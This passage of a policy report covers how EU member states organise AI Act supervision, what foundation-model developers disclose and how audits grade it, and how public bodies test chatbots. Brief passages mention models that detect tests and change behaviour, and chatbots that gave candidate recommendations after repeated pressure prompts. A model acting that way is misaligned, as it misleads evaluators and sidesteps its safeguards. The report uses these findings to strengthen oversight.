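| Netherlands | Digital infrastructure inspectorate, coordinating with the data protection authority | Draft law of April 2026 | Ten sector authorities in all, including both coordinators |

The choice matters for foundation models because different regulators can oversee products that use the same model. Suppose a developer updates its model and it starts to misread dates in a small country's language. A medical device that summarises patient records, a bank's chatbot and a recruitment tool all run on that model, and users complain about each one. Any single complaint would look like a fault in one product, but an official who saw all three would have good reason to suspect the model.

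In Cyprus, one body, the Commissioner of Communications, is the market surveillance authority, notifying authority and contact point. The three complaints are therefore more likely to reach the same office, which can also send the request to Brussels itself. But one telecoms regulator then has to understand recruitment and banking as well. Pinto left out product regulators whose existing powers extend to AI, so a country that appears to have a single authority may have others in practice, and the complaint about the medical device could still go to one of them.

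Spain founded a specialised AI agency, AESIA, before the AI Act entered into force. According to CMS, the Spanish bill would give the agency oversight of most of the banned practices, the transparency rules and high-risk systems in five of the eight sensitive areas listed in the Act. An agency that deals only with AI can build knowledge of models from case to case, which is harder for a regulator that rarely handles AI cases. But sector authorities keep part of the work in Spain too, and the agency's full role depends on a bill that was still pending in June. Poland's bill goes further and would create a new AI commission, which would have to hire staff and learn the markets from scratch.

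Germany's network regulator takes complaints about AI, checks them and passes them to a specialist authority where necessary. It would send a complaint about a bank's chatbot to the financial supervisor, for example, but handle one about a recruitment tool itself. According to Schäfer in *Bundesnetzagentur*, a new coordination centre inside the regulator is meant to help other authorities with complex questions and keep their interpretations of the AI Act consistent. Because complaints arrive in one place, staff have a chance to notice when several concern the same model.

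The division of responsibilities below that entry point is complicated. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* notes that each federal state's authorities supervise its own use of AI, for example in schools and the police. Cabas Arráiz classes Germany as centralised, while the Institut für Europäische Politik (2026), a Berlin think tank, calls the structure "networked". "Networked" fits better because a complaint may still end up with any of several regulators.

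Italy's choice of a cybersecurity agency suits cases in which somebody attacks an AI system or tricks it into revealing data. A security agency may not be the best judge of a recruitment tool that treats women unfairly, and it will probably need help from the equality or data protection authorities in such cases. The date fault in the example is neither an attack nor discrimination, so the agency would also need people who can test ordinary product behaviour. Financial supervisors have a separate role under the Italian law.

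**Many authorities and a coordinator.** In Ireland, Finland and the Netherlands, the three complaints could go to three regulators, each of which would know its own market well. The medicines authority, for instance, would understand how serious a wrong date in a patient record is. But no one would see the link between the cases unless the regulators shared details, and the coordinator would have to make them do so.

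When Ireland designated its 15 authorities, it announced that it was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules, Euronews (2025) reported. Nine months later, the central office meant to coordinate those authorities was still only planned. The Dutch draft divides coordination between two bodies but makes only one of them the contact point, so the two will need to agree on who decides whether a model case is worth sending.

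Most countries will face this problem to some degree. Cabas Arráiz places about two thirds of the 30 countries in the group that spreads supervision across sector regulators, and about a quarter in the centralised group. The exact shares are doubtful because the centralised group includes Austria and Belgium, which had not appointed anybody by June, and the Netherlands, whose draft law names ten authorities. Moving the Netherlands to the first group would make the majority larger. Pinto's earlier sample of 14 national designs shows a similar pattern, with between one and 13 market surveillance authorities per country, although some designs were unofficial drafts.

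The surveys therefore give fairly good support for a shared desk for model questions, placed at the contact point. The desk would log complaints from all the country's regulators, recording the product, its provider, the model and version, the language and the date. When several entries point to the same model, the desk would ask the regulators to repeat one another's tests and then prepare the request to the AI Office. The country's authorities can set this up by agreement, whichever body leads. None of the surveys compares how well the designs handle cases, so the evidence doesn't favour any one lead body.

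A country should also consider who controls the lead body. In Hungary, the Minister for Enterprise Development is both the market surveillance authority and the contact point. Because the same minister is responsible for business, the independence the Act requires is harder to demonstrate. Germany has put an AI surveillance chamber with "complete independence" inside its network regulator.

### What the offices publish about their own work

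The easiest information to find is which authority is responsible for what, because the Act requires countries to publish it. Germany's contact point publishes the names, responsibilities and email addresses of the country's authorities, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. The contact point's listed tasks also include reporting under the Act where the other authorities do not report directly, but not publishing complaint figures or decisions.

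Guidance and plans are also fairly common. Germany and Austria run service desks for companies with questions about the Act. The two Dutch coordinators published recommendations on how to organise supervision before the government had a draft law, and Latvia's responsible ministry published a report on its options. Companies can use such documents to prepare, but the public learns little from them about how an authority handles the cases it receives.

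Results are harder to find. Market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission every year, but the Commission's description of that duty does not mention publication. An office could publish a version of this report with little extra work, since it has to collect the figures anyway. Article 57 does require authorities to put online their annual reports, or summaries of them, on regulatory sandboxes, which are schemes where companies try out new systems under supervision.

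The EU's common database will be the main public register of high-risk systems, so a national office has little reason to build a second one. A public list of the models behind local products would be more useful to researchers, but a company may regard its choice of supplier as a business secret. It is safer to keep those details in the shared desk's internal log and publish only totals.

Rules on conflicts of interest deserve more attention, because few people understand foundation models and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. Members of the EU's scientific panel must publish a declaration of interests. The Act calls for national authorities to be impartial, but does not require their officials to publish anything similar. A national office could apply the panel's rule to its senior staff and outside experts, as far as national employment and privacy law allows.

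It is hard to tell how common these practices are, because Pinto, the Future of Life Institute and Cabas Arráiz identified the authorities but did not count annual reports, published decisions or complaint statistics. The German, Austrian, Dutch and Latvian examples show that authorities can publish at an early stage, but four countries are too few to establish what is normal.

### What confidentiality allows

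Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information that they obtain in their work. This includes trade secrets, source code, and information whose release would damage an investigation, court proceedings or public security. An office that received a developer's technical documentation through the AI Office could not publish it.

The confidentiality duty protects information that companies hand over, but it does not make all of an authority's work secret. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions for using a household product, an authority can warn the public without revealing how the chatbot works.

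Article 75d(4) requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on AI systems, but this duty does not extend to national authorities. For example, the AI Office must publish a decision that a large developer's chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine, but whether a national authority publishes the same finding about a local firm's chatbot depends mainly on national law. A country could remove that difference by giving its own authorities a matching duty in its implementing law, and the many countries with bills still in parliament could add it to them.

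Without waiting for a new law, an office can normally publish:

- **Responsibilities and contacts**, including which authority takes complaints about which products and who handles questions about models;
- **Guidance and blank forms**, such as a complaint form that asks for the product version and the full conversation;
- **Complaint totals**, by sector and outcome, with the usual time to a first reply;
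- **Totals of requests to the AI Office**, with the time each kind of request took but without the names of companies;
- **Its rules on conflicts of interest**, and declarations from senior staff and outside experts where national law permits;
- **A yearly account of staff and spending**, based on the figures it already reports to the Commission.

The office can add final decisions to the list where national law allows it, after removing trade secrets and personal data. It should let the company mark what it considers confidential, but the office should decide what to remove, since a company may try to mark the whole text.

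In a small country, published totals can reveal which company was investigated. If only one bank offers an AI chatbot, a line reading "banking chatbots: one investigation" identifies that bank. An office with few cases can combine sectors or report every two years, and give the detailed figures only to the Commission.

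## What developers disclose and how to check it

A national office depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models. The AI Act requires developers to document a good deal, but the public sees only a small part of it.

### The documents and who can read them

Under the Act and the Code of Practice, the provider of a foundation model produces up to five documents:

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
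|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI of the Act) | All model providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | The same providers | Companies that build products on the model |
| Summary of training content | All model providers | Everyone |
| Safety framework | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in a shortened version |
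| Model report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in a shortened version |

Developers who follow the Code usually combine the technical documentation and the downstream information in one Model Documentation Form. All three groups of readers learn the model's name, its EU release date, its general architecture and the broad kinds of data behind it. For other items, the European Commission's form gives each group a different level of detail:

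| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 15 to 50 billion | The same range |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Steps to find bias in the training data | Description | Description | Nothing |
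| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

The rounding can affect the one-third test for companies that modify a model. If an authority knows only that the original training took on the order of 10^24 operations, the threshold could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24. An authority handling such a case should ask the AI Office for the more precise number.

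The form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 includes evaluation results in the technical documentation. An authority investigating a biased recruitment tool would receive a description of how the developer looked for bias in its data, but no test scores for men and women. It would have to request those separately. The Code allows this because signatories agree to supply additional information that an authority needs to supervise if the AI Office requests it.

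An inspector can suggest that the local software firm put the question to the developer first, because the firm may get an answer sooner that way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to answer a downstream provider's further questions within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. That is about half the time the AI Office has in a high-risk case. The firm is entitled only to what it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own duties, and the developer can still protect trade secrets.

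**The summary of training content** is the only one of these documents that every provider must publish. The Commission's six-page template covers the provider and the model, the sources of the data, and how the provider handled copyright reservations and illegal content. The section on sources has separate fields for public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models).

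The fields on web pages are the most demanding. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a provider should name its crawlers (programs that copy websites automatically), say when they ran, describe the type of content and list the top 10% of the domains it copied. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A newspaper could use this information to see whether a developer had copied its site and which crawler to block.

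The template does not require developers to list individual works, so a novelist cannot expect to find a particular book in a summary. Developers can also give the amount of data in broad ranges. Open Future, a digital-policy organisation that had proposed precise figures, criticised this in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* as a dilution of its plan.

The provider must post the summary on its website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2025). It must do so by the time the model enters the EU market.

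**The safety framework and the model report** concern only models with systemic risk. A framework describes how a developer will assess and limit severe risks across its models, and a model report applies the framework to one model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its sections include monitoring after release, the use of outside assessors and the division of responsibility inside the company.

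Signatories give the AI Office the model report by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not provide for sending a copy to national authorities. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to an existing model, or safer.

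A reader without technical training can often tell a useful entry from an empty one. These examples are invented:

| Document and field | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: bias in the data | "We counted male and female names next to 200 job titles and rebalanced the 40 most uneven." | "We use industry-standard methods to address bias." |
| Downstream information: suitable products | "Suitable for drafting and summarising. We have not tested it for ranking people or in Maltese." | "Suitable for a wide range of business uses." |
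| Training summary: web pages | "ExampleBot, January 2024 to March 2025; news sites, forums and shops; list of domains attached." | "Publicly available internet data." |
| Safety framework: response to danger | "If a novice can carry out a cyberattack with the model's help, the chief risk officer must block the release." | "We will respond appropriately to emerging risks." |
| Model report: test results | "An outside team got past the safeguards in 9 of 300 attempts. After changes, it succeeded in 2." | "The model performed well in extensive safety testing." |

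The useful entries contain a fact that somebody could check or a commitment that the company could break.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code has three chapters, and the Transparency chapter contains the documentation form. In the Copyright chapter, signatories promise to obey robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website crawlers should avoid, and not to get around paywalls. They also promise to take steps against outputs that reproduce copyrighted works, and to give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain. For models with systemic risk, the Safety and Security chapter covers frameworks, model reports, internal responsibilities and incident reporting.

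In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Domyn and Pleias. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek were not on the list.

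Signing the Code doesn't change a developer's legal duties, but when the Commission checks signatories, it focuses on whether they follow the Code (European Commission, 2025). A signatory can still be in breach of the Act, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Following the Copyright chapter does not amount to compliance with copyright law either.

The benefit to a national office is mostly practical. Signatories have to publish a contact address for documentation requests and keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after release, and an official knows roughly what their files contain. The Act requires developers to publish a training summary whether or not they have signed. An office should therefore record who has signed, but not treat a signature as evidence of good disclosure.

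### What audits have found

The broadest audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. A different mix of companies or questions can cause part of such a drop, so it does not show that each developer became more secretive.

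Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that these five may want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little reason to aim for the top. Developers also scored much higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to update them. This may mean that contact with an auditor improves disclosure, or just that more transparent companies are more willing to take part.

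A high score on the index doesn't reliably show that a developer has met a particular legal duty. IBM and Writer were among its most transparent companies, but by early December 2026, researchers who search for training summaries had found none from either and listed six of the two companies' models as lacking one.

#### How researchers grade the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, who work mainly at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, divided the template into 242 checks in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). For example, they check separately whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. A sufficient answer scores 1, a partial answer 0.5 and an insufficient one 0, and important questions carry more weight. The scores produce a transparency grade, for whether the information is clear, complete,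 consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, for whether people can access and understand it.

In January 2026, the team found only four summaries, plus a document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model that resembled one. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The four summaries scored between 82% and 93% for transparency, while Microsoft's document scored 33%.

One researcher scored each document and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Their agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because the second researcher could see the first one's scores. The published totals also differ from the averages the described method should give. For the Swiss model Apertus, the eight transparency section scores average 95%, but the published total is 93%. An office should pay more attention to the missing fields than to small differences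 in the totals.

The grades are not legal findings either. The researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who filled them in, so a provider can lose points without breaking any rule. They also assessed the documents from the outside, so a detailed entry about data the developer never used could still get a good grade.

#### How many summaries exist

In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, in the documents that accompany their models. Three months later, the leading developers had still not published training data summaries, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) in Tech Policy Press. When the news outlet Euractiv asked about the missing summaries in January 2026, Google and OpenAI said they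 were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

The number rose around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. By then, all six developers that had published nothing in January had published at least one. The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped. Between August and December, the Commission also sent information requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some of the increase will have come from new models and better searching.

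The lab also lists 46 models that it believes should have a summary but do not. Fourteen are Google's and six are Anthropic's. The list is preliminary. For instance, Google uses one summary for a whole family of models, so the lab and Google may disagree about which models the summary covers.

The summaries of the best-known developers are of middling quality at best. Of the 64 that the lab had graded by December, 15 got a B or better for transparency, 46 got a C or C+, and three got a D or D+. For usefulness, 27 of the 64 got a D+ or lower. The table gives a selection:

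| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

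NVIDIA, which has not signed the Code, did better here than the signatories OpenAI and Anthropic. Small developers and publicly backed projects take most of the top places, perhaps because they have fewer commercial secrets and simpler datasets. The image company Bria, for example, trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires little detail about such data.

The same faults recur across the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes finding summaries only after following several links or by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used, so nobody can look up which pages were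 in it. Some wording was too vague to test, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

Few developers have responded to the grades in detail. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four providers whose summaries they had assessed. By the time they wrote their paper, only the Apertus team had replied. It confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

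#### Safety frameworks

There is less evidence on the safety documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that match the safety measures in the Code's third draft. The comparison helps readers find what a company has promised on a given subject. It does not show whether the company kept the promise, and the draft differs from the final Code. Outsiders can't properly check completeness because the full model reports go only to the AI Office.

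### What disclosure can and cannot do

Outsiders have learned things from even imperfect summaries that they could not easily have learned elsewhere. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the lab found that these often differ in important ways, including the date each model entered the EU market. That date helps a national office work out whether the duties for a model apply now or only from August 2027. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions Polish legal and administrative texts and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. If a Polish authority received complaints about poor answers in Kashubian, it could start by looking at the Kashubian pages.

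Missing disclosures can also give an AI office specific questions to ask. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be lawful if Sol is a version of Luna without significant differences, so an office could ask OpenAI how the two differ.

Developers object that detailed summaries would reveal trade secrets. The best example is probably the list of crawled domains, which a competitor could use to build a similar dataset. To protect trade secrets, the Commission limited the list in its template to the top domains and used ranges for the amounts of data. NVIDIA's better grade also suggests that a commercial developer can disclose more than most of its rivals do. Secrecy is a poor reason to leave out a crawler's name, which rights holders need to block it.

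Another objection, mainly to publishing frameworks and model reports, is that a precise description of a safeguard could help somebody defeat it. The Code lets developers cut such details from the public version, while the AI Office receives the full one. This seems a reasonable compromise, although the public has to trust the AI Office to notice if a company cuts too much.

Even full disclosure may not show whether the most capable models are safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. The sentencing software, COMPAS, is secret for commercial reasons, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company released the method. But some recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so even an honest and complete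 report of the results may mislead. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason for an office not to treat a full set of documents as evidence that a model is safe.

### A public register with a checklist

The audits support a public register that links each model in use in the country to the documents its developer has published. A national office could set this up without new powers. Local companies, journalists and rights holders now have to search for these documents one developer at a time. *EU AI Act*, an online dataset of training summaries, exists because there is no single official collection. It has one row for each field of each summary, so developers are easy to compare.

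The names of the local products that use each model belong in the shared desk's internal log, so the register should list only the models. An office could start with the 20 or 30 models that appear most often in complaints, public contracts and companies' own announcements. If only one local company uses a model and has not said so publicly, the office can leave the model out or list it among the widely used models on the EU market. Each entry would contain:

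- the developer, the exact model version and its EU release date;
- the chapters of the Code that the developer has signed;
- links to the training summary and to any public copyright policy, safety framework or model report;
- a saved copy of each document with the date, because developers can change a page without notice;
- the developer's contact address for downstream providers;
- the result of a short checklist, the date of the check and the developer's reply.

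The checklist should record facts and leave the legal verdict to the AI Office. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that are supposed to tell companies which parts of the Act apply to them. The researchers ran six invented cases through eight of the tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The tools often simplified or left out important duties, and the reports tended to repeat the law instead of explaining who should do what. The researchers warn that such tools can create a false sense of compliance. To avoid this, the checklist should use entries such as "no crawler named, checked on 3 December 2026" instead of green ticks.

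Blankvoort and colleagues' findings are detailed enough to fill in a short checklist for two real documents, the summary for Apertus and the Phi-4 document from Microsoft. The percentages are their transparency scores from January 2026:

| Question | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a summary due yet? | Yes, the model came out in September 2025 | Not until August 2027, because the model came out in December 2024 |
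| Is it labelled as the summary that the Act requires? | Yes | No, the title is "Data Summary" |
| Is it published with the model? | Yes, as a PDF | Yes, as a file in the model's online repository |
| Is it clear which models it covers? | Yes, four versions | Yes, judging by its place in the Phi-4 repository |
| Does it follow the template? | Closely | No, sections are missing and the numbering differs |
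| Public datasets | Complete (100%) | Almost empty (4%) |
| Private datasets | Complete (100%) | Partial (54%) |
| Web pages and crawlers | Complete (100%) | Empty (0%) |
| Users' data | Complete (100%) | Missing (0%) |
| Synthetic and other data | Complete (100%) | Almost empty (9%) |
| Copyright reservations and illegal content | Complete (100%) | Partial (52%) |

A provider can also score 100% by clearly answering "no", for example because it used no data from users. This is better than leaving the field blank, because the reader then can't tell whether the provider did not use the data or did not want to say.

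For Apertus, the office would link the summary and note that a few fields contain irrelevant material. The Phi-4 document needs more work. Its answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". An official with no technical training can see that this does not answer the question.

Microsoft released the model before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to publish a summary for it, so the poor result is not evidence of a breach. The office could write to Microsoft, publish the reply and warn local companies that they will learn little from the document. For a model released after August 2025, it could also send the list of gaps to the AI Office.

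Two officials should fill in the checklist separately and then compare their answers. This would test agreement better than the Dublin study did. The office should then give the developer a week or two to correct mistakes or point to documents the officials missed. The summaries are hard to find, so some apparent gaps will turn out to be documents on an obscure page.

A developer's summary is the same in every country, so the 27 member states don't each need to check it. They could divide the models among themselves through the AI Board and share the results, or link to the Dublin grades where these exist. Each office would then add national details, such as which models matter in its country and whether the documents mention the country's language. Sharing would also make it easier to keep the results up to date, as the number of known summaries doubled in the four months to December 2026.

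Several audits found missing, hidden or vague documents, which is strong evidence that such a register would fill a gap. It is much less certain that it would make developers disclose more. When the number of summaries rose, the lab's public grades and the date on which fines became possible had both been online for months, so either could have caused the rise.

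## Tests of models that a public body can run

Developers' documents record only what they chose to measure and disclose. A national office can gather its own evidence by testing models. The simplest kind of test, a behavioural test, needs no special access. The tester asks a model questions through its ordinary interface and scores the answers. Other tests need the developer's cooperation or the AI Office's legal powers.

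### What each level of access allows

| Level | What the tester can do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use a chatbot as a customer would | What users saw at the time of the test |
| Developer interface | Send many questions automatically and choose the model version and settings | How the model behaves as a component of other companies' products |
| Safeguards removed | Test the model with the developer's filters switched off | What the model could do if somebody got around the filters |
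| Model internals | Examine the parameters and the calculations behind an answer | Whether questioning has missed a behaviour, and sometimes what causes it |

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers the wrong fee for a transfer. An inspector using the public interface can prove that the answer is wrong, but can't tell whether the cause is the model, the bank's instructions or an old price list that the chatbot searches. The inspector can use the developer interface to send the model the same question with the bank's instructions and the correct price list. If the answer is right, an old price list was probably the cause. If it is still wrong, and another developer's model answers correctly with the same material, the inspector has good reason to suspect the model.

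The inspector needs the bank's records for this comparison. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical outside regulator sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while the company that deploys a bought-in model also has its logs, instructions and document stores. A national authority can see more than the typical regulator because it can demand these records from the bank.

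Researchers call it "black-box" access when a tester can only ask a model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access also covers some of the model's internals, and "white-box" access covers all of them. Grey-box access can include the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. A tester who can see these can estimate how often the model will give a wrong date without asking the question hundreds of times. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access also allows attacks on the model that reveal weaknesses ordinary questioning misses.

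Developers mostly decide how much access outside testers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats access to the developer interface, preferably with adjustable settings, as the minimum for a serious outside assessment, and notes that even this is usually up to the developer. Developers worry that outsiders with full access could copy a model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

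Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their parameters. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such models to study the removal of dangerous material from training data as a safeguard for biological AI. The safeguard worked, but further training could undo it. A national office could legally download the same kind of model, but it would need suitable computers and specialists to learn much from the internals.

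*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that external researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in a developer's controlled tests. For example, a developer in California is unlikely to notice that its chatbot gives the wrong deadline for Latvian child benefit, but a Latvian official can check it in a minute.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority ran a test of this kind before the national election of October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice, Euronews reported. It then compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting guides.

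Two parties, the far-right PVV and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, came first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%, according to the authority's press release, reproduced in PONT Data&Privacy's *AP warns* (2025). Fifteen parties had won seats in the outgoing parliament. If each party had the same number of profiles, an adviser that always chose the matching party would have put these two first in about 13% of cases. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, "were almost never suggested", according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

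A gap of this size is hard to explain by chance or by a few badly written profiles. The test does not show the cause, but the authority did not need to know it to warn voters against using chatbots for voting advice. It also called on the providers to stop their systems from being used as voting guides. The authority had collected the answers itself, so it had few company secrets to protect when it published the results.

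The problem affects younger voters most. In a survey described by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

The authority reportedly repeated the exercise with five models before the 2026 municipal elections. According to Beeble, a company blog, fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties are important in Dutch municipal politics. A blog is a weak source, but the result is plausible because small local parties publish little that a model could learn from.

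### Two American tests that others can copy

Voting advice is hard to score because it is partly a matter of judgement. Answers about voting rules are easier to score because an official source usually gives the correct answer. McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots and search tools on such questions in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, for NPR, the US public radio network. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the test before the November 2026 midterm elections.

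The testers used common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word. Between 24 July and 20 October, they collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report error rates on voting questions of one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

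A national office would need far fewer than 150,000 answers. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 questions to six models in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions that contained false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish.

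Before scoring the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled full answers from official sources. An AI model compared each response with the compiled answer, and seven analysts then sorted the responses into four main categories: complete, incomplete, outdated or wrong. In English, 12% of the responses were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were incomplete. The "incomplete" category is worth copying because a voter who follows a correct answer that omits a required document can still be turned away.

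Error rates from different tests are not comparable. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 test by Forum AI, nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That test used different questions and a different definition of an error from the other two tests. An office should therefore publish its questions and scoring rules with its results, and compare chatbots only within the same test.

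#### The dispute over interfaces

Anthropic objected that Innovating for the Public Good had done part of its research through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers on the two interfaces and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). That comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

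Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google raised a similar objection to an earlier test, and that Anthropic planned to introduce its election safeguards in the chatbot first. De la Fuente and colleagues also used the developer interface for five of the six models they tested, and list this as a limitation.

An office that wants to warn the public about a chatbot should test the version the public uses. The developer interface is more suitable for finding out what a local company gets when it builds on the model. An office that uses the developer interface to save time should repeat part of the test on the public version and publish both sets of answers.

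#### What single questions miss

NPR also ran its own small test of five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, so a test that stopped after the first question would have recorded five refusals. But after two or three prompts, including a claim that the user was in a hurry, four of them listed candidates.

OpenAI replied that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said requests for voting recommendations appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample week in September. Both replies are about how often the problem occurs, which a test with invented conversations cannot measure. An office should report separately how a chatbot behaves under pressure and how it answers ordinary questions.

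The cause of an error may also lie outside the model. In October 2026, a polling firm admitted making up most of its results. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found 869 chatbot answers that quoted the firm's polls, mostly with links to websites that collect polling figures. The non-profit could trace the error because it had saved the links as well as the answers. If an office finds that a chatbot's wrong deadline comes from an old government page, correcting the page is the quickest remedy.

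### Testing in smaller languages

Both American tests found that models performed worse in Spanish than in English. Across the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish is one of the world's most widely spoken languages, so the gap may well be wider in Estonian or Maltese, but confirming this would require tests in those languages.

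Public institutes have jointly tested models in several languages. The international network of AI safety institutes, which includes the EU, began these tests in November 2024 by giving the open-weight model Llama 3.1 standard questions on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, reported in a summary that testing across languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

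The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its second testing exercise in Paris in February 2025. The exercise tested how well Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 follow safety rules in ten languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It also compared AI scorers with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Korea AISI's summary lists imperfect translation, subjective scoring and the limits of automatic evaluation among the lessons.

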